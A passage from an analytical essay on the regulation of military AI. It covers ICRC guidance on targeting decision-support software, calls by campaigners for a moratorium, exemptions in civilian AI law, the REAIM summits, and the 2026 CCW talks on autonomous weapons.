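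Developers should also test the software against realistic civilian behaviour and enemy deception, and retest it whenever its purpose or function changes. States must include the software in their legal reviews of weapons if it is part of how they use a weapon. After operations, armies should examine how users responded to its advice, and suspend a system that shows problems until they have fixed and retested it. The ICRC also covers detention, where software might recommend whom to lock up and for how long. It wants the authorities to stay in direct contact with detainees, partly because guards who talk to them notice problems early.

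The ICRC rules out using decision-support software in nuclear command and control. It also rules out feeding the software's target profiles or recommendations directly into weapons that attack people autonomously. The second prohibition would prevent the direct connection that Stop Killer Robots warned about.

Much of the rest depends on an army's good faith, because the ICRC sets no minimum time for a review and no maximum error rate. Armies buy these systems largely to act faster than the enemy, so careful review may be the first thing they give up, and outsiders would rarely find out.

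### Stop Killer Robots asks for a halt and new law

The reports from Gaza led Stop Killer Robots to pay more attention to decision-support systems. In August 2024, Stop Killer Robots (2024) told the GGE that it was "horrified" by reports of minimal human approval. In *Will REAIM live up to its…aims?* (2024), it noted that the United States had also used such systems to identify military objects in Iraq and Syria. By October 2025, Stop Killer Robots (2025) was also listing Ukraine and Yemen as places where such systems had been used.

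The campaign also objects to this software as a form of digital dehumanisation. A person who approves a strike on a data profile may never consider the human being it describes, even though the decision is formally theirs. In February, Stop Killer Robots (2026) rejected every military tool, weapon or not, that turns someone into "a data point for killing". On a strict reading, that would rule out even a slow and accurate system that recommends people as targets, which the ICRC would allow within its constraints.

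The campaign also differs from the ICRC in wanting new law. In its 2025 submission, it argues that a treaty on autonomous weapons "alone may not be enough" and asks states to develop other legal instruments to preserve meaningful human control. It has given less detail about what these instruments would contain than about its proposals for autonomous weapons.

States discussed military AI in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026, in the first such exchanges under the UN. Stop Killer Robots made a statement there, and its Youth Network argued that automation bias and time pressure undermine accountable decisions even when a human nominally oversees them. The Youth Network asked for legal limits on the most dangerous uses. In its briefing for the meeting, Human Rights Watch joined Stop Killer Robots in calling for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions", to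 last until states had secured, among other things, reliable data, predictable and explainable systems, and a speed and scale that users can cope with. Klare reports that the United States did not attend, Russia firmly opposed binding measures, and the participants reached no consensus on what to do.

The campaign also signed Access Now's *Joint statement on AI in warfare*, along with 136 other organisations. The statement came out on the day the exchanges opened, according to CADE's *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military*. The signatories want states to stop using AI, including language models, for targeting and to be open about its current role in their wars. They ask companies not to sell decision-support systems for human targeting. They argue that even systems for non-lethal purposes should stay out of military decision-making until genuine accountability and meaningful human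 control are possible.

This demand is broader than the moratorium. An army might argue that a recommendation is only one of several things it considers, and so isn't "the basis" of its decision, but it could not say that AI played no part in targeting. The joint statement also rejects the idea that a human in the loop or better technical safeguards can currently fix the problem. On this point the signatories disagree most clearly with the ICRC, which mostly recommends such fixes.

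The statement quotes Anthropic as saying that today's leading AI systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the warning concerns weapons that operate without human approval. A company can consistently believe it and still think its model is useful to an analyst who checks the results.

### Could the software protect civilians?

Supporters of AI targeting expect it to be more accurate, and easier to audit because the systems record the data they use. The ICRC accepts part of this case. Some armies already use computers to estimate civilian casualties, and software could help a commander choose a less destructive munition. It could also search public sources for signs of civilians in a city, track groups of people fleeing, or recognise the red cross on a hospital roof. Since attackers must take all feasible precautions, the ICRC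 wants armies to consider building tools specifically to protect civilians. But it insists that a person must still make the legal judgement.

The joint statement replies that AI has in practice made warfare more violent and destructive. Gaza and Iran show that AI targeting can accompany enormous destruction, but not how much of it resulted from the software and how much from commanders' orders. Human Rights Watch gives a better answer to the claim about auditing, which is that a record of the data does not explain how a system got from the data to its recommendation, and secrecy may keep outsiders from seeing either.

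Greater accuracy also helps less if the software greatly increases the number of attacks. Suppose an army hits 10 targets a day and one is a mistake. If new software halves the error rate but lets the army hit 100 targets a day, it will make five mistakes a day. If the army instead kept to 10 targets a day and used the time saved to check each one more thoroughly, it would make fewer than one mistake every two days.

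## Why voluntary commitments are said to leave out the gravest risks

Most of what governments have agreed specifically about military AI is voluntary. In February 2026 they met in Spain for the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series that produces documents without legal force. Stop Killer Robots told them beforehand that "unenforceable guidelines" were not enough. Its complaint fits into a broader argument:

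1. Military AI can kill people on a large scale.
2. Binding laws on AI mostly exempt military uses.
3. The international commitments that remain are voluntary.
4. Voluntary commitments set no limits that anyone can enforce.
5. The gravest uses of AI are therefore the least regulated.

Stop Killer Robots has stated most of this argument, though not in numbered steps. Its *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023) repeats a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that autonomous weapons can be weapons of mass destruction. An army that doesn't need a pilot for each drone can launch as many as it can buy. The campaign makes the third and fourth points in its criticism of REAIM. It comes close to the argument's conclusion when it complains, in *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road*, that states are considering protections for civilian life while militaries get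 "free rein" to develop and use autonomous weapons. The second premise, as a claim about exemptions in particular laws, and the ranking in the conclusion are reconstructions.

The ICRC shares the concern about large-scale harm and wants binding rules, but it is less dismissive of voluntary ones. In its 2021 position, it treats common policy standards and guidance on good practice as a complement to new law. In a 2023 statement urging states to start negotiating a treaty, it cited the first REAIM summit as a sign of "appetite for political action".

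### What civilian AI law leaves out

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It therefore places no duties on software that ranks people as targets if only armies use it, although it classes software that ranks job applicants as high-risk. The Act still covers the civilian use of products that also have military customers. Its preamble justifies the exemption partly on the grounds that public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

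The Council of Europe's AI convention, a treaty opened for signature in 2024, excludes national defence. The organisation's founding statute had already put defence outside its remit.

The UN General Assembly also treats military and civilian AI separately. Its Resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), "does not cover" civilian AI. It affirms that IHL and human rights law apply to military AI at every stage from design to decommissioning. But it mostly encourages governments to talk, assess risks and share what they learn, and creates no new obligations.

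The second premise is true of these two binding texts, but military uses of AI that are exempt from them are still subject to other law. An army that uses AI to bomb a market, for example, must still obey the rules on distinction and proportionality. The argument therefore supports only a narrower conclusion, that the gravest uses of AI have few binding rules written specifically for them. Whether the general rules are enough is the same question as in the dispute about existing law.

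Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta (2026), in *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*, object to separating the rules for military AI from those for civilian AI. Joris works for the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, and the other two work for Privacy International. Writing after the UN's June exchanges on military AI, they argue that armies use the same general-purpose models as civilians and often buy them from the same companies. They conclude that governments should build on their existing AI rules and add special ones only where war requires them.

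They also think the discussion has focused too narrowly on IHL. Suppose an army records the faces of everyone who passes a checkpoint and later uses the pictures to fill a target list. IHL governs the attacks, but the right to privacy already applied when the army took the pictures. That right still applies in wartime, so ethical principles can't replace it. Companies also received little attention in Geneva, although they supply the models, cloud computing and maintenance.

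This is a good argument for applying human rights law earlier, but a weaker one for extending the existing AI rules. It builds on the EU Act and the Council of Europe convention, which both exclude defence. It also draws on a 2024 General Assembly resolution that asks states not to use AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law, but that resolution covers only non-military AI. Governments would have to rewrite these texts before the texts could restrain an army.

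Stop Killer Robots and the ICRC both want separate rules on weapons and the use of force. Neither proposes to put armies under civilian AI law. Stop Killer Robots says the AI tools discussed at REAIM should face "the same legal scrutiny" as autonomous weapons, which would place more legal rules on the military.

### Declarations and summits

The United States announced its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy at the first REAIM summit, in The Hague in February 2023. It asks states to review the legality of new systems, test them, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 states have endorsed it. The first version also asked for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the revised version of November 2023 dropped that sentence.

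Stop Killer Robots called the declaration's commitments among the weakest any state had proposed in the UN talks. It pointed out that the text prohibits nothing, not even weapons that target people or that nobody can meaningfully control, and doesn't specify which limits on time, area or force an army should set. The campaign also considered the declaration a retreat by the United States, which had put forward a joint proposal with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom that accepted a ban on some autonomous weapons.

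Some of these criticisms are about vagueness, which is a different fault from having no legal force. Governments could write a precise ban into a voluntary text, or write a treaty that only repeats general principles. A treaty still adds legal obligations, even though no international police force enforces it. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, for example, requires its parties to punish violations in their own courts, and to give six months' notice and explain their reasons if they want to leave.

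A government can drop a voluntary commitment by not endorsing the next one. More than 50 states endorsed the 2023 Call to Action from The Hague, and more than 60 endorsed the Blueprint for Action from the 2024 summit in Seoul. Fewer states endorsed the 2026 Pathways to Action. Early reports counted 35 endorsements among the 85 states at that year's summit, and the number had reached 40 by 26 February, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies. China and the United States both endorsed the 2023 document, only the United States endorsed the 2024 one, and neither endorsed the 2026 one.

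Defenders of voluntary texts say they spread good habits sooner. A defence ministry can start testing its software and training its officers the day after a summit, whereas a treaty has to be negotiated, ratified and brought into force. The United States similarly argued in a paper of 4 November 2026 that governments could apply a non-binding text immediately and revise it as technology and military practice changed, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a report on a Japanese news site.

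This argument has some force, since governments have been discussing autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014 and have not produced a treaty. But the same American paper proposed finishing a first version of the non-binding text by the end of 2029, while seven states that wanted a binding protocol proposed having a draft ready in 2027. Ratification would take more time, but on the American timetable a non-binding text would lose much of its advantage in speed.

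The summits have had some effect on diplomacy. The Netherlands and South Korea started REAIM and also sponsored the General Assembly resolutions that led to the June exchanges, and RSIS sees the two efforts as complementary. SEPOS, the Swiss state secretariat for security policy, wanted the 2026 summit to advance practical measures, but said that responsible military AI also needs a clear legal framework. It is much harder to establish whether armies test their systems better because of these documents. Endorsements show what governments are willing to say, and a ministry that signed may have been testing its software carefully anyway.

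### The attempt to start treaty talks in 2026

On 5 October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric jointly appealed for a treaty by 2026, arguing that clear red lines "will benefit all States", as Computer Weekly reported. Treaty negotiations had not started when they renewed the appeal on 25 August 2026. They warned that the world was now "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

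In September 2025, 42 states jointly declared that the GGE's draft text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, more than 70 states held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

On 29 October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee adopted a draft resolution by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. The committee had approved the previous year's draft by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The new draft went further by calling on the CCW's parties to proceed to negotiations, yet it received seven more votes in favour. But it did not say that the result had to be binding, so a vote for the draft was not necessarily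 a vote for a treaty.

The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia objected to the rules of procedure, which forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, and the parties never adopted an agenda. After a final night of arguing over a few words, the talks ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report.

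日本時事新聞 compares the decision with three proposals:

| | Text to be written | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference paper | Binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
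| Decision | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The GGE now has two years to write an instrument that sets out how IHL applies to autonomous weapons and how states should carry it out. Its previous task was only to assemble "elements" for such a text. It must also consider whether the law needs to be codified or developed, and recommend whether the parties should adopt the result as a binding protocol. It will meet for 20 days in total, though the seven states wanted more than that in 2027 alone. The first session begins on 1 March 2027.

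The United States argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if armies use them properly. Russia again maintained that existing IHL governs the technology. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called the outcome "a significant step forward" in a government release reproduced by Ziegler. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", but was somewhat encouraged by the large majority in favour. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots said that delaying a binding instrument "puts civilians and humanity at risk". A diplomat from a country that wants new law told Reuters the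 result was disappointing but could have been much worse.

The Swiss are right that drafting an instrument is a step beyond listing its elements. But the GGE still works by consensus, so a government that refused to negotiate a binding protocol in 2026 can also refuse to recommend one in 2028.

### Could a majority go ahead?

Under Article 8 of the CCW, any party may propose a new protocol to the UN Secretary-General, who then asks the other parties whether to hold a conference on it. If a majority of at least 18 parties agrees, the Secretary-General must convene the conference and invite all states. The CCW has 128 parties, so a majority is 65. Human Rights Watch reported in September that 70 parties supported moving to negotiations.

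In principle, supporters could start talks under Article 8 without the consent of Russia or the United States. Some of the 70 may not want to, because a government that likes the CCW for including the military powers has a reason not to force a conference on them. Article 8 also requires states to adopt a new protocol the same way they adopted the convention itself, which was by consensus in 1980. Opponents would surely insist on consensus again, so they may still be able to block a protocol after negotiations begin.

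The alternative is to leave the CCW. Human Rights Watch (2021) recommended either an independent process, like those that produced the landmine and cluster-munition treaties, or one mandated by the General Assembly. A coalition press release published by UNA-UK that year compared the situation to the one that led to those two treaties. Human Rights Watch (2022) blamed the CCW's lack of progress on its parties' lack of common purpose, decisions by consensus, the absence of deadlines, and threats to inclusivity. The new mandate sets a deadline but keeps decisions by consensus.

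### A treaty without the main military powers

The United States, Russia and Israel would probably stay out of a stricter treaty negotiated outside the CCW, and China might too. Critics expect such a treaty to bind the countries least likely to misuse the weapons. In 2024, Japan's government asked for effective rules rather than legally binding ones, and for all countries with the technology to take part. Otherwise, Japan might accept limits that Russia and North Korea do not.

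The ICRC replies that treaties have successfully banned or restricted other weapons, including anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaties banning these two weapons, yet the parties to the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. A treaty can also affect manufacturers in countries that stay out. Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs, announced in 2016 that it would stop producing them, citing the political climate among its reasons.

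These effects have limits. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024, and Russia has used both types of weapon there. Lithuania left the cluster-munition treaty in March 2025. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland then gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack, and all five withdrawals had taken effect by February 2026. Ukraine said it was suspending the landmine treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension.

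The withdrawals are serious evidence against the ICRC's reply. Only five of the more than 160 states that had joined the treaty left, but they were the ones it would have burdened most. States that fear a stronger neighbour may respond the same way to a treaty on autonomous weapons, especially if they have fewer soldiers and hope to compensate with machines.

The ban on blinding lasers is a more encouraging example, since the United States, Russia and China all joined it. But armies gave up little by accepting that ban because they did not yet rely on the weapon, whereas many now expect a great deal from autonomous weapons.

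The objection that a treaty would lack the main military powers also applies to voluntary commitments. Russia never endorsed the Political Declaration, and neither China nor the United States endorsed the 2026 REAIM document. If a treaty without the main military powers changes little, a voluntary text without them probably changes even less.

### Checking compliance

It would be hard to check whether armies were obeying a treaty on autonomous weapons. Inspectors can count landmines and watch soldiers blow them up. But some drones can attack with or without a pilot's approval, and an army could switch modes with a software update after an inspection. Even with a drone's wreckage, investigators might not be able to tell whether a person or software chose the target.

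The landmine treaty has no standing inspectorate either. Its parties submit annual reports, and campaigners compare those with what they find on the ground. The ban on blinding lasers has no verification system at all. These examples show that states will accept a weapons treaty without inspections. But mines leave physical evidence and injure people, so outsiders have a good chance of catching a government that lies about them.

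Some of the proposed rules would be easier to check than others. If a company advertises a drone that can find and attack people by itself, or an army orders a thousand of them, investigators have evidence to examine. It is much harder to find out whether an officer kept a search area small enough on a particular night. A treaty could require weapons to record who activated them, in which mode, and what sensor data triggered each strike. Investigators would still need the army to hand over the records, and would have to trust that nobody had altered them.
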